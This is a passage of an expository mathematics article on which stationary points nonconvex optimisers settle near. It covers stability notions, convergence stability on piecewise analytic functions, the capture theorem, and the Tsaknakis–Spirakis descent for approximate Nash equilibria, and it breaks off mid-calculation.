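# Which stationary points nonconvex optimisers settle near: isolated minima, saddle points and connected minima

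## What it means for an optimiser to settle near a point

Mathematical optimisation is the search for inputs at which a function takes a low value. The function might give the energy of a molecule, or the error of a statistical model on its data. An iterative optimiser starts from a guess and repeatedly takes steps that should lower the function. On a convex function, which is shaped like a single bowl, this usually leads to the lowest value. Many functions of practical interest are nonconvex, with several valleys and with ridges, passes and flat stretches between them. On these functions, an optimiser that uses only the slope at its current position can settle at different kinds of points. At an isolated minimum, it returns to the same point after a small displacement. It settles at a saddle point only if it arrives along exactly the right path. Where minima are connected, it can settle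 at a neighbouring minimum instead.

### Gradient descent and the points where it stops

The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of first derivatives of f at x. It points in the direction in which f rises most steeply, and its length is the slope in that direction. Gradient descent, the simplest iterative method, steps the opposite way:

x ← x − η∇f(x)

The positive number η is the step size. For f(x) = x² the gradient is 2x, so each step multiplies x by 1 − 2η. Starting from x = 1 with η = 0.1, the steps give 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on towards 0.

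The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f, describes how the gradient changes from point to point. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of f along a set of perpendicular directions. A positive eigenvalue means that f bends upwards along that direction, and a negative one means that it bends downwards. If the eigenvalue is zero, f has no second-order curvature along that direction, though it may still bend because of higher derivatives.

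Gradient descent stops moving where the gradient is zero. *On Convergence Lemma and Convergence Stability for Piecewise Analytic Functions* (Deng, Li and Li, 2022) uses a definition that also covers functions with kinks. A point is stationary if the slope is at least zero in every direction, so no direction lowers the function to first order. The bottom of |x| is stationary, although the function has no gradient there. A computer with finite precision can rarely land exactly on a stationary point, so the paper also defines a δ-stationary point, where the slope in every direction is at least −δ.

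The distance from a δ-stationary point to the nearest stationary point depends on the function. For x², the δ-stationary points are all the points within δ/2 of the minimum. For x⁴, which is much flatter near its minimum, they are all the points within the cube root of δ/4. When δ = 0.001, these distances are 0.0005 and about 0.063, so the second is more than a hundred times the first.

Five one-line functions cover most of the types of stationary point. Each has one at the origin.

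| Function | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Type | One step of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | isolated minimum | x becomes (1 − 2η)x |
| x², as a function of (x, y) | 2 and 0 | one of a line of minima | x becomes (1 − 2η)x, y stays |
| x² − y² | 2 and −2 | strict saddle | x becomes (1 − 2η)x, y becomes (1 + 2η)y |
| x³ | 0 | degenerate, neither minimum nor maximum | x becomes x − 3ηx² |
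| −x² | −2 | maximum | x becomes (1 + 2η)x |

An isolated local minimum has no other local minimum in some neighbourhood. The second function has a minimum at every point of the line x = 0, so none of its minima is isolated. A strict saddle is any stationary point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, which includes the maximum of −x². This definition is useful because what matters for an optimiser is whether the function curves downward in some direction.

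A stationary point is degenerate if its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, in which case second derivatives alone may not determine its type. For example, x³, x⁴ and −x⁴ all have a zero second derivative at the origin, but x⁴ has an isolated minimum there, −x⁴ has a maximum, and x³ has neither because it increases on both sides of the origin.

### Four things "converges" can mean

A statement that an optimiser converges can refer to any of these:

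- the function values approach a limit;
- the gradients tend to zero;
- the iterates (the successive positions x₀, x₁, x₂, …) approach a set of stationary points, in the sense that their distance to the set tends to zero;
- the iterates approach one particular point.

The standard theorems for gradient descent on nonconvex functions prove the first two claims, and the third if the iterates stay in a bounded region, but they don't prove the last.

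The usual assumptions are that f has a lower bound and is L-smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For x² the constant L is 2. Smoothness limits how wrong the slope at the current point can be about the function a short way off, and a short calculation turns this into a guaranteed drop at each step:

f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(xₖ)‖²

If η is below 2/L, the factor in front of the squared gradient is positive, so the function value never rises. Since f is bounded below, its values converge. Each step lowers f by at least this factor times the squared gradient. The total drop is finite, so the squared gradients have a finite sum and tend to zero.

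In the Stanford lecture slides *Gradient descent on nonconvex smooth functions*, Pilanci shows that with step size η = 1/L, the smallest squared gradient norm among the first k iterates is at most 2L/k times the gap between the starting value of f and its greatest lower bound. If L and the gap are both 1, 20,000 steps are enough to find a point with gradient norm 0.01 or less. Pilanci adds that the guarantee does not distinguish minima from maxima or saddles. In *Stationary points, non-convex optimization, and more*, Kakade says that it is computationally difficult to determine which kind of point the method has come near.

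The textbook result about the iterates themselves concerns their accumulation points, the points they come arbitrarily close to infinitely often. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) proves that with a fixed step size below 2/L, every accumulation point of gradient descent is stationary. If the iterates stay bounded, it follows that their distance to the set of stationary points tends to zero. If they are unbounded, they may have no accumulation points. For example, on f(x) = 1/(1 + x²), gradient descent from x = 1 moves right forever. The function values and gradients tend to 0, but the iterates move further and further from the only stationary point, the maximum at the origin.

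Even bounded iterates may not converge to a single point. *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions* (Absil, Mahony and Andrews, 2005) quotes a counterexample that Haskell Curry gave in 1944. The function is zero on the unit circle and positive elsewhere, and its surface outside the circle has a gully that spirals inwards with infinitely many turns. Steepest descent follows the gully, getting ever closer to the circle but never ceasing to go round it, so every point of the circle is an accumulation point. The steps shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, like that of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so the path can keep circling.

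AdaGrad, a method that scales its steps down as past gradients accumulate, can also spiral as in Curry's sketch. *On the Iterate Convergence of AdaGrad for Generalized Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026) includes an L-smooth function on which AdaGrad's iterates stay inside the unit disc, their radius r tends to 1, and their angle grows roughly like −ln(1 − r), without limit. *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization* (2026) has a related counterexample to convergence in the parameters, in which plain gradient descent spirals on a sphere towards a circle of latitude.

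Convergence to one point therefore needs a further assumption about the shape of the function near its stationary points, as *Optimization with First Order Algorithms* (2024) notes. One sufficient condition is that the stationary points lie apart, because bounded iterates cannot jump between them once the steps are shorter than the gaps.

Absil and colleagues instead require the function to be analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. This condition permits whole curves of stationary points. The gradient of an analytic function cannot be too small while the function value is still well above its limit (the Łojasiewicz inequality makes this exact). They use this to bound the total length of all the steps, which rules out circling forever. They prove that the iterates either run off to infinity or converge to a single point.

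The theorem also assumes that each step lowers f by at least a fixed fraction of the gradient norm times the length of the step. This rules out long sideways steps that barely lower f. Gradient descent with η below 2/L meets this condition, but some trust-region methods, which minimise a simplified model of f within a limited radius at each step, do not. Absil and colleagues give the example of (√(x₁² + x₂²) − 1)² + x₃², whose minima form a circle. A trust-region method can satisfy the customary decrease condition on this function and still loop endlessly towards the circle.

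Even on convex functions, it can be hard to prove that an optimiser's iterates converge to a point when its function values are known to converge. Yurii Nesterov published an accelerated version of gradient descent in 1983, and its function values were known to approach the minimum at a faster rate than those of the plain method. Whether its iterates approach a single minimiser remained open until Jang and Ryu (2025) proved that they do in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, relying heavily on ChatGPT to find the argument. For plain gradient descent on convex functions, both kinds of convergence were already known.

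An optimiser can converge to a point that is not stationary. For example, suppose gradient descent on x² starts at x = 1 and uses step size 1/(2(k + 1)²) at step k, counting from k = 1. The iterates converge to 1/2, where the slope is 1, because the steps shrink too fast for them to reach the minimum at 0. Theorems with varying step sizes usually exclude this by requiring the step sizes to have an infinite sum.

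### Staying near a point and returning to it

Stability describes what happens to iterates that start close to a given stationary point z. *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* (Absil and Kurdyka, 2006) gives the standard definitions for gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent follows in the limit of very small steps. The definitions for iterates are essentially the same.

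The point z is Lyapunov stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance r > 0 such that iterates that start within r of z always stay within ε of z. It is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and iterates that start close enough to z converge to it.

On x² in one variable, with η below 1, the origin is asymptotically stable because each step shrinks the distance to it by the same factor. If x² is instead treated as a function of two variables, x and y, every point on the line x = 0 is a minimum. Gradient descent started at (0.1, 0.1) shrinks the first coordinate to zero and never changes the second, so the iterates converge to (0, 0.1). They never move farther from the nearby minimum at (0, 0), but they don't converge to it either. Each minimum on the line is therefore Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable.

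The origin is unstable for the other three functions in the table. On x² − y² with η = 0.1, y grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, so a displacement of one millionth exceeds 1 after 76 steps. On −x² the iterates move away at the same rate. On x³, iterates that start just to the right of the origin approach it, but those that start to the left move away, which is enough to make it unstable.

For analytic functions, Absil and Kurdyka proved that a point is Lyapunov stable under gradient flow if and only if it is a local minimum, and asymptotically stable if and only if it is an isolated local minimum. The Hessian does not need to be positive definite at an asymptotically stable point. For example, the origin is asymptotically stable for x⁴, even though the second derivative is zero there. For gradient descent with discrete steps, stability also depends on the step size η. On x² with η above 1,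 each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

These notions describe one method at a time. Deng and colleagues introduced convergence stability, which covers a broad class of descent methods. A point is convergence-stable if every method in the class ends arbitrarily near it after starting nearby and running to high enough precision. The origin is convergence-stable for x² in one variable, because any such method must finish between −δ/2 and δ/2, where the derivative is at most δ in absolute value. But it is not convergence-stable for x² in the plane, since a method that starts at (0, 0.1) is already at a stationary point and may stop there.

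### Every start nearby and almost every start

Asymptotic stability and convergence stability are claims about every starting point in some neighbourhood. Many results on saddle points are weaker in that they hold only for almost every starting point. In *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, Muşat and Boumal (2026) say that a method avoids a point if the set of starting points from which it converges to that point has Lebesgue measure zero, which in the plane means zero area. If the starting point is drawn from any distribution with a density, the method then converges to the avoided point with probability zero.

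Gradient descent with a small step converges to the saddle of x² − y² from (1, 0) and every other point on the line y = 0. The line has no area, so gradient descent avoids the saddle from almost every start, although some starts at every distance from the saddle lead to it. Pilanci's example of a double well, ¼(x² − 1)², has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at 0. With small steps, moderate positive starts lead to 1, moderate negative starts lead to −1, and only a start at exactly 0 stays at the maximum. The sum of ten copies of this function, one for each of ten variables, has 59,049 stationary points, of which 1,024 are minima, and gradient descent avoids the rest from almost every start.

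Neither description fits x³. Every start slightly to the right of the origin converges to it and every start slightly to the left escapes, so about half of the nearby starts lead to the origin, which is neither all of them nor a negligible share.

By contrast, we learn very little about a point from knowing that some start leads to it. *Reachability of gradient dynamics* (Josz and Ouyang, 2025) proves that such a start exists for every stationary point that is not a local maximum, whether saddle or minimum, on a wide class of smooth functions that includes the smooth semi-algebraic ones. If the step sizes stay below 1/L and have an infinite sum, then arbitrarily close to the stationary point there is another start from which gradient descent converges to it. For a local minimum, the paper also cites a result that with step sizes below 2/L, the iterates from every nearby start stay near and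 converge to some local minimum, though perhaps not the one they started beside, as in the valley.

A guarantee that holds for almost every starting point is reassuring only if the starting point is random. People often choose it by hand, and a natural choice can be one of the exceptions. Kakade warns that setting all the weights of a neural network to zero often puts the optimiser exactly on a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent never moves.

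## An isolated minimum of a piecewise analytic function

An isolated minimum can hold the iterates from every start in some neighbourhood, for many methods at once. *Characterizing Parametric and Convergence Stability in Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Optimizations* (Deng, Li and Li, 2022) motivates convergence stability with two practical questions. The first is whether the δ-stationary points that a finite-precision optimiser returns approach an exact stationary point as δ goes to zero. The second is whether the optimiser finishes close by if the returned point is moved slightly and the optimiser is run again from there. At a convergence-stable point, the answer to both is yes. On piecewise analytic functions, the convergence-stable points are exactly the isolated local minima.

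A piecewise analytic function is built from finitely many analytic functions and maximum operations. Polynomials are piecewise analytic, and so is |x|, the maximum of x and −x. The error functions of most neural networks are also piecewise analytic, including those of networks built from the unit max(0, t). Deng and colleagues assume the domain is closed and bounded, so every sequence of iterates has at least one accumulation point.

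### Three properties of the method

Let x₀ be the start and x₁, x₂, … the later iterates. If a method stops, count its last point as repeated forever, so that every run is an infinite sequence. The limit points of a run are its accumulation points, so a run that stops has only one, its last iterate. Convergence stability covers every method whose runs have these properties:

- **Ultimately decreasing:** every limit point x̄ satisfies f(x̄) ≤ f(x₀).
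- **δ-result-stationary:** every limit point is δ-stationary.
- **λ-path-bounded:** on the straight segment between any two successive iterates, f never exceeds f(x₀) + λ. In symbols, f(θxₖ₊₁ + (1 − θ)xₖ) ≤ f(x₀) + λ for every k and every θ between 0 and 1.

A method in this class may increase f at individual steps, as long as f stays below f(x₀) + λ and ends no higher than it began.

The ceiling applies to whole segments because a long step can pass over a hill. On the double well f(x) = ¼(x² − 1)², a method could start at 1.1, where f is about 0.011, and jump to −1, where f is 0. The end point is stationary and lower than the start, so the method is ultimately decreasing and δ-result-stationary. But the segment crosses the hill at 0, where f = 0.25, so any λ below 0.238 rules out the jump.

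Gradient descent on an L-smooth function satisfies the path bound for every λ if its step size is below 2/L. Each point on the segment from xₖ to xₖ₊₁ is where a shorter step would have landed, and no step of size below 2/L raises f. If f changes by at most G per unit of distance, any other method that never raises f from one iterate to the next is λ-path-bounded when its steps are shorter than λ/G. Deng and colleagues also include bundle, subgradient and gradient sampling methods, which are designed for functions with kinks, in the class when their steps are small enough.

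### The definition and the theorem

A stationary point x\* is (r₀, λ)-convergence-stable if the following holds:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every δ₁ < δ, every λ₁ < λ, every start x₀ within r₀ of x\* and every method with the three properties for δ₁ and λ₁, almost surely lim sup ‖xₖ − x\*‖ < ε.

The last condition means that all iterates from some iteration onwards lie within ε of x\*. The starting point can be any point of the ball, so "almost surely" refers only to random choices inside the method. The point x\* is convergence-stable, without qualification, if the statement holds for some positive r₀ and λ.

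The definition fixes the radius r₀ and the ceiling λ before ε, so a user who wants the run to finish closer to x\* needs only a higher precision, not a closer start or a lower ceiling. It fixes δ before the start and the method, so one precision works for every permitted start and method. The definition does not require the iterates to converge, so for a given δ, a method could keep moving among the δ-stationary points within ε of x\*.

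Deng and colleagues proved that a stationary point of a piecewise analytic function is convergence-stable if and only if it is an isolated local minimum. Their proof uses a slightly different property, that f(x) > f(x\*) for every other x near x\*. An isolated minimum always has this property, because a nearby point with the same value would also be a minimum. The converse holds for piecewise analytic functions but can fail for other functions.

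### Why saddles and non-isolated minima fail

The function f = x² − y² has a saddle at the origin, and at the starting point (0, 0.01) its value is −0.0001. An ultimately decreasing method that starts there can only end where x² − y² ≤ −0.0001, and every such point has |y| ≥ 0.01. So no method in the class can finish closer than 0.01 to the saddle, whatever its precision. Similar starting points exist at every distance from the saddle, so shrinking r₀ does not help.

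Suppose x\* is convergence-stable with radius r₀, and let x₀ be any point within r₀ of it. Methods run from x₀ at higher and higher precision have limit points that come arbitrarily close to x\*, and none of these points has a value above f(x₀). Since f is continuous, f(x\*) ≤ f(x₀). This holds for every x₀ in the ball, so x\* minimises f over that ball, which excludes saddles, maxima and inflection points such as the origin of x³.

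The last step is to exclude ties. If another point x′ in the ball had the same value as x\*, it would also be a local minimum and therefore stationary. A method started at x′ may then stop there at once, however small δ is, and never come closer to x\*. Deng and colleagues give the example |x + 1| + |x − 1|, which equals 2 everywhere between −1 and 1. The minimum at 0 fails for this reason, as do the minima of x² in the plane.

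### How a ring of higher values fences the iterates in

The other direction uses what Deng and colleagues call the convergence lemma. Every isolated local minimum x\* of a piecewise analytic function has a ball around it in which points of small slope occur only close to x\*. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every δ-stationary point in the ball lies within ε of x\*.

Given the lemma, the proof needs only a fence that keeps the iterates in the ball:

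1. Choose r₀ so small that the lemma holds in the ball of radius r₀ around x\* and f is higher than f(x\*) everywhere else in it.
2. Consider the ring of points whose distance from x\* is between 0.8r₀ and 0.9r₀. It is closed and bounded, so f has a lowest value m on it, and m > f(x\*). Let λ₀ be half the difference, (m − f(x\*))/2.
3. Since f is continuous, there is a radius r₁ below 0.8r₀ within which f is at most f(x\*) + λ₀.
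4. Start within r₁ of x\* and use a method with λ below λ₀. Along its whole path, f is at most f(x₀) + λ, which is less than f(x\*) + 2λ₀ = m. The path therefore never touches the ring. It consists of connected segments, so it could not get out without crossing the ring, and all the iterates stay within 0.8r₀ of x\*.
5. The limit points are δ-stationary and lie in the ball. By the lemma, a small enough δ puts all of them within ε/2 of x\*, so from some iteration onwards the iterates are within ε.

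These steps do not use the assumption that the method is ultimately decreasing. The path bound alone keeps the iterates inside, and the lemma determines where they can end. The assumption matters for the opposite direction, where it prevents a method from climbing back to a saddle.

### Why points of small slope gather at the minimum

If f is analytic, with no maximum operations, the lemma follows from the Łojasiewicz inequality. Near x\*, this inequality gives constants c > 0 and α between 0 and 1 such that

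‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c|f(x) − f(x\*)|^α

At a δ-stationary point the left side is at most δ, so f(x) exceeds f(x\*) by at most (δ/c)^(1/α), which goes to zero with δ. Because x\* is strictly the lowest point nearby, only points close to x\* have values this close to f(x\*).

The lemma does not give the δ needed for a given ε, and that δ can be very small. For x¹⁰, the δ-stationary points are those within (δ/10)^(1/9) of the origin. With δ = 0.001 this distance is about 0.36, and reducing it to 0.01 requires δ = 10⁻¹⁷. Deng and colleagues attribute the lack of quantitative results to the generality of the functions and methods they treat.

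Kinks add a further difficulty because slopes can tend to zero near a point that is not stationary. Let f(x) be x² for x ≥ 0 and x for x < 0. Just to the right of the origin the slope is close to zero, but at the origin itself f falls at rate 1 to the left. Gradient descent from 0.5 with a small step size slowly approaches the origin and never crosses it. Deng and colleagues call a point limit stationary if there are δ-stationary points arbitrarily close to it for every δ > 0. This definition also includes stationary points. To prove the lemma, they have to show that x\* has no other limit stationary points near it.

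They do this by stratification, which cuts a set into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together in an orderly way. Hassler Whitney introduced the technique for sets defined by complex analytic equations, and Stanisław Łojasiewicz extended it to sets defined by real analytic equations and inequalities.

We first rewrite each maximum with an absolute value, since max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2. The signs of the quantities inside the absolute values (positive, negative or zero) divide the domain into finitely many regions, and on each region f agrees with a single analytic function. For |y| + x², the regions are the upper half-plane, the lower half-plane and the line y = 0. Stratification then cuts the regions into smooth connected pieces, which may be points, curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional counterparts. If a piece A lies on the edge of a piece X, the two satisfy Whitney's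 condition (a): as points of X approach a point of A, every direction along A becomes arbitrarily close to some direction along X.

Now suppose a sequence of points converges to a point z, and the steepest downhill slopes at those points tend to zero. Infinitely many of the points lie in one piece X, and z lies either in X or in a piece A on its edge. If f fell at a positive rate at z along some direction within the piece that contains z, then by Whitney's condition the points of X close to z would have nearly the same direction available, and f would fall along it at nearly the same rate. This contradicts the slopes along the sequence tending to zero, so f must have zero slope at z along the piece that contains z.

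Let P be the set of all points with zero slope along their own piece. Every limit stationary point is in P. Because the pieces come from analytic functions, P has finitely many connected parts within them, and f is constant on each part because it does not change along a curve on which the slope is always zero. If points of P other than x\* lay arbitrarily close to x\*, one of the finitely many parts would contain such points arbitrarily close to x\*, and by continuity f would equal f(x\*) on all of that part. That contradicts the assumption that x\* is strictly lowest, so x\* has a neighbourhood that contains no other point of P.

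The lemma follows by contradiction. If it failed, this neighbourhood would contain a sequence of points whose slopes tend to zero but which all stay at least some fixed distance from x\*. A subsequence would then converge to a limit stationary point in the neighbourhood other than x\*, but there is none.

The construction can be done by hand for |y| + x². The slope is at least 1 in the half-planes y > 0 and y < 0. On the line y = 0 the function is x², whose slope vanishes only at the origin, so P contains only the origin. For δ below 1, the δ-stationary points are the points on the line within δ/2 of the origin.

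The argument requires finitely many parts, and Deng and colleagues give a counterexample in which the building blocks are infinitely differentiable but not analytic. They also treat the case where f is a single maximum of finitely many continuously differentiable functions. In that case, a point is convergence-stable if and only if it is both the only minimum and the only stationary point in some neighbourhood. With analytic building blocks, an isolated minimum cannot have other stationary points arbitrarily close by, so there is no need to check for them separately.

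### A radius for the neighbourhood

The fence argument also yields numbers. In their Corollary 6.1, Deng and colleagues suppose that x\* is the only minimum point of f within distance r, and define

λ₀ = ½(lowest value of f where 0.8r ≤ ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ 0.9r, minus f(x\*))

r₁ = the largest radius, up to 0.8r, within which f ≤ f(x\*) + λ₀

The corollary states that x\* is then (r₁, λ₀)-convergence-stable.

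For the double well f(x) = ¼(x² − 1)² at x\* = 1 with r = 0.5, the ring consists of the intervals from 0.55 to 0.6 and from 1.4 to 1.45. The lowest value of f on the left interval is f(0.6) = ¼(0.36 − 1)² = 0.1024, and the lowest on the right is f(1.4) = 0.2304. λ₀ is half the smaller value, or 0.0512. Then f(x) ≤ 0.0512 when |x² − 1| is at most √0.2048, or about 0.4525, which near x\* gives x between about 0.740 and 1.205. The right-hand end is closer to 1, so r₁ ≈ 0.205.

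Therefore, any method in the class that starts between 0.795 and 1.205 with λ below 0.0512 stays between 0.6 and 1.4. With δ = 0.01, it ends within about 0.005 of the minimum. Gradient descent with any step size below 1/2 is in the class, because it stays where f is below 0.1024, and the second derivative 3x² − 1 is below 4 there.

The true limit on the radius is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. For any smaller radius, a sufficiently small λ keeps the iterates from crossing the hill at 0. A larger ball contains starting points to the right of √2, where f is above 0.25. From there a method can cross the hill to −1 without f rising above f(x₀). Gradient descent with small steps would not cross, but convergence stability must hold for every method in the class.

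As printed, however, the corollary is false. Consider the function with f(0) = 0 and derivative f′(x) = x(x − 0.3)², which is

f(x) = 0.25x⁴ − 0.2x³ + 0.045x²

The derivative is negative to the left of 0 and positive to the right, except at 0.3, where it is zero. So 0 is the only minimum, and r = 1 meets the corollary's condition. The lowest value on the ring is f(0.8) = 0.0288, since f(−0.8) = 0.2336 is higher. This gives λ₀ = 0.0144. f reaches 0.0144 at about −0.325 on the left and only at about 0.708 on the right, so the formula gives r₁ ≈ 0.325.

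This radius includes the stationary point 0.3, and gradient descent started there never moves. If it starts slightly to the right, say at 0.32, and takes small steps, it converges to 0.3. The corollary therefore fails for a whole interval of starting points.

The proof of the theorem avoids this because it first shrinks the ball until the convergence lemma holds in it, a step the corollary leaves out. If f has a continuous gradient, it is enough to choose r so that no other stationary point lies within 0.8r of x\*. If f has kinks, no other limit stationary point can lie within that distance either. In the example, r = 0.3 is small enough. The ring then starts at 0.24, where f ≈ 0.000657, and the formula gives λ₀ ≈ 0.000328 and r₁ ≈ 0.073. The origin is still convergence-stable, as the theorem requires, but the guaranteed radius is less than a quarter of the one the printed formula gives.

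### The older capture theorem

The capture theorem, a result of this kind, appeared in optimisation textbooks long before 2022. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* proves it for gradient descent, following a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas. The theorem assumes that the gradient is continuous, the step sizes are at most some number s, each step lowers f and every accumulation point is stationary. It also assumes that x\* is a local minimum with no other stationary point nearby. Under these assumptions, there is an open set S around x\* such that once an iterate enters S, all later iterates stay in S and converge to x\*.

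This proof also confines the iterates near x\*, but it does so by limiting the length of the steps instead of the height of the path. The gradient vanishes at x\*, so steps that start near x\* are short. One can therefore choose a small ball inside a larger one such that no single step from the small ball leaves the larger one. Let S be the part of the larger ball where f is below its lowest value on the shell between them. All of S lies in the small ball. A step from S stays in the larger ball and lowers f, so it ends in S. The iterates therefore have an accumulation point, which must be stationary, and x\* is the only candidate.

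In the textbook chapter *Line-Search Algorithms on Manifolds* (2007), Absil, Mahony and Sepulchre prove the theorem for any rule that computes the next iterate from the current one without increasing f. They require the step length to tend to zero as the iterate approaches x\*, in place of the bound on the step sizes. In *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2024), Rebjock and Boumal let the step depend on all earlier iterates as well, and extend the theorem to compact sets of minima.

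The condition on step lengths excludes some reasonable methods, such as exact line search, which moves to the lowest point along the downhill direction, however far away that is. In the slightly tilted double well ¼(x² − 1)² + 0.01x, the left minimum is lower than the right one. From any point just to the right of the right-hand minimum, an exact line search crosses the hill and lands in the left well, even though the right-hand minimum is isolated. The path bound of Deng and colleagues excludes this jump because of the height of the hill.

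*Line-Search Algorithms on Manifolds* also has a counterpart to the argument against saddles. Suppose x\* is not a local minimum, and all stationary points in some compact neighbourhood have the same value as x\*, as is always the case near a stationary point of an analytic function. If a method never raises f and starts at a nearby point with a lower value than x\*, it must leave that neighbourhood at some iteration. Otherwise, it would have a stationary accumulation point with value f(x\*), which is higher than the starting value. This conclusion is stronger than that of the argument for convergence stability, which shows only that the iterates cannot end at x\*.

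*An Abstract Lyapunov Control Optimizer* (Bensaid, Poëtte and Turpault, 2024) proved that isolated minima are Lyapunov stable for gradient descent with backtracking, without assuming that f is analytic. At each iteration, this method resets the step size η to a fixed value, then divides it by a constant until f drops by at least a set fraction of η‖∇f‖².

| Result | Function | Near x\*, besides x\* itself | Method | Conclusion |
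|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture theorem | continuous gradient | no stationary point | never raises f; steps shrink near x\* | iterates converge to x\* |
| Bensaid and colleagues | continuous gradient | no point as low as x\* | gradient descent with backtracking from a fixed trial step | iterates stay near x\* |
| Deng and colleagues | piecewise analytic | no local minimum | may raise f, but not above f(x₀) + λ | iterates end within ε of x\* |

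The capture theorem gives exact convergence, but S depends on the method and its step sizes. Convergence stability gives one neighbourhood and one precision for a whole class of methods, including some that increase f at some steps, and it allows f to have kinks. Its conclusion is weaker because the iterates only come within ε of the minimum, but a method of finite precision can't do better.

Keeping the iterates near x\* requires weaker assumptions on f than making them converge. The proof of the capture theorem keeps them in S using only the fact that x\* is a strict local minimum. The absence of other stationary points nearby, which is guaranteed when f is analytic, matters only for where the iterates end up.

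Keeping the iterates near the minimum requires some control over long steps. A common variant of backtracking starts each search from the previous step size multiplied by a constant greater than 1, so the trial steps can grow from one iteration to the next. Bensaid and colleagues found no bound on these steps and left open whether isolated local minima are stable for this variant.

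## A Nash equilibrium algorithm that can stop at its worst case

The idea of convergence stability came from a puzzle in game theory. A well-known algorithm for two-player games can in theory finish with a large error, but in experiments it almost never did. The algorithm works by descent, and its worst cases are stationary points, so whether it can end at one from a random start depends on whether iterates stay near these points once they get close.

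### Games and regret

In a two-player matrix game, one player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. Two matrices, R and C, list the payoffs of the row player and the column player, on a scale from 0 to 1. Players may randomise, so let x and y be the vectors of probabilities they give to their rows and columns. A player's regret is the most they could gain by changing strategy while the opponent's strategy stays the same:

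f_R(x, y) = max(Ry) − xᵀRy

f_C(x, y) = max(Cᵀx) − xᵀCy

Here max means the largest entry of a vector. In a Nash equilibrium both regrets are zero, and in an ε-approximate equilibrium neither exceeds ε.

John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but finding one seems intractable even with two players. Researchers therefore ask how small a regret an algorithm can guarantee in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the game's size. As Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022) recount in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, the best guarantee fell from 3/4 to 1/2, then to 0.382 and 0.364. Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis then lowered it to 0.3393, which remained the record for about 15 years.

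### Descent on the larger regret

The Tsaknakis–Spirakis algorithm minimises f = max(f_R, f_C), the larger of the two regrets. This function has kinks where a player's best reply changes or where the regrets cross. It is nonconvex because x and y multiply each other. Its lowest value is zero, at the equilibria, but it can have other stationary points. The descent repeats three steps:

1. Hold one player's strategy fixed and adjust the other's until the two regrets are equal, without raising the larger one.
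2. Solve a linear program to find the direction in which f falls fastest.
3. Stop if f falls at a rate of at most δ in that direction. Otherwise take a step and return to the beginning.

This takes on the order of 1/δ² iterations. *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a game with two rows and two columns in which the descent can stop where both players get 0.5 and either could get 1 by switching strategy. The stationary point alone therefore guarantees only a 1/2-approximate equilibrium.

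A second phase improves on this. At the stationary point, the row player uses strategy x\* and the column player uses y\*. The dual of the linear program, its companion problem, gives a best reply w to y\*, a best reply z to x\*, and a weight ρ between 0 and 1. Let λ be the row player's gain from using w instead of x\* against z, and μ the column player's gain from using z instead of y\* against w.

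Since no direction from (x\*, y\*) is downhill, the regret there is at most the smaller of ρλ and (1 − ρ)μ, which is at most λμ/(λ + μ) for every ρ. If λ ≥ μ, the algorithm also considers a mixture of w and x\* played against z, which has regret at most (1 − μ)/(1 + λ − μ). The case λ < μ is symmetric. The algorithm outputs whichever pair has the smaller regret. The worst combination is μ ≈ 0.5825 and λ ≈ 0.8128, where both bounds equal about 0.3393.

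For years it was unclear whether the algorithm could do this badly or whether a better analysis would lower the bound. Chen and colleagues proved that 0.3393 is exact by constructing games that attain it, which they call tight instances. They then ran the algorithm on 49 tight instances from about 19 million starting points in total. Only two runs ended with a regret above 0.339, and all the others ended near zero. Chen and colleagues left open which stationary points the descent can easily reach.

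### A bad point that attracts

In the first version of their 2022 paper, Deng and colleagues answered part of this question with a tight instance whose bad stationary point is stable. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.6607, 0.6607 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.0988 |
| Row 3 | 1, 0 | 0.1703, 1 | 0.1703, 0.0988 |

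Row 2 with column 2 is an equilibrium in which both players get the maximum payoff. The bad point is row 1 with column 1, where each player gets 0.6607 and could get 1 by switching, so each has a regret of 0.3393. This is an odd place to stop because row 2 gives its player a higher payoff than row 1 whatever the other player does, as does column 2 compared with column 1.

Deng and colleagues call a stationary point strict if f rises at a positive rate in every permitted direction. They verify this through a uniqueness test for linear programs and leave out the calculation, but for this game it is short. Suppose the row player moves a small probability p from row 1 to the other rows, and the column player moves a small probability q from column 1 to the other columns. To first order, the regrets change by

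row player: 0.6607q − 0.3393p

column player: 0.6607p − 0.3393q

Each player's move lowers their own regret but raises the opponent's almost twice as fast. The two changes add up to 0.3214(p + q), which is positive, so at least one regret rises and f rises with it. Both players have to leave their first strategies to reach the equilibrium, and doing so initially raises f.

A strict stationary point of this function is an isolated local minimum, so it is convergence-stable. Deng and colleagues also prove that f never exceeds its current value on the segment from one iterate to the next, so the descent is one of the methods that convergence stability covers. If the starting point is drawn from a distribution with positive density everywhere, it has a positive probability of falling in any given ball around the bad point. The descent therefore has a positive probability of ending at that point,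 up to its precision.

Deng and colleagues do not say how large this probability is, and they list the size of such regions as an open question. For this game we can find a lower bound. If both players move the same probability t from their first strategy to their second, the larger regret is

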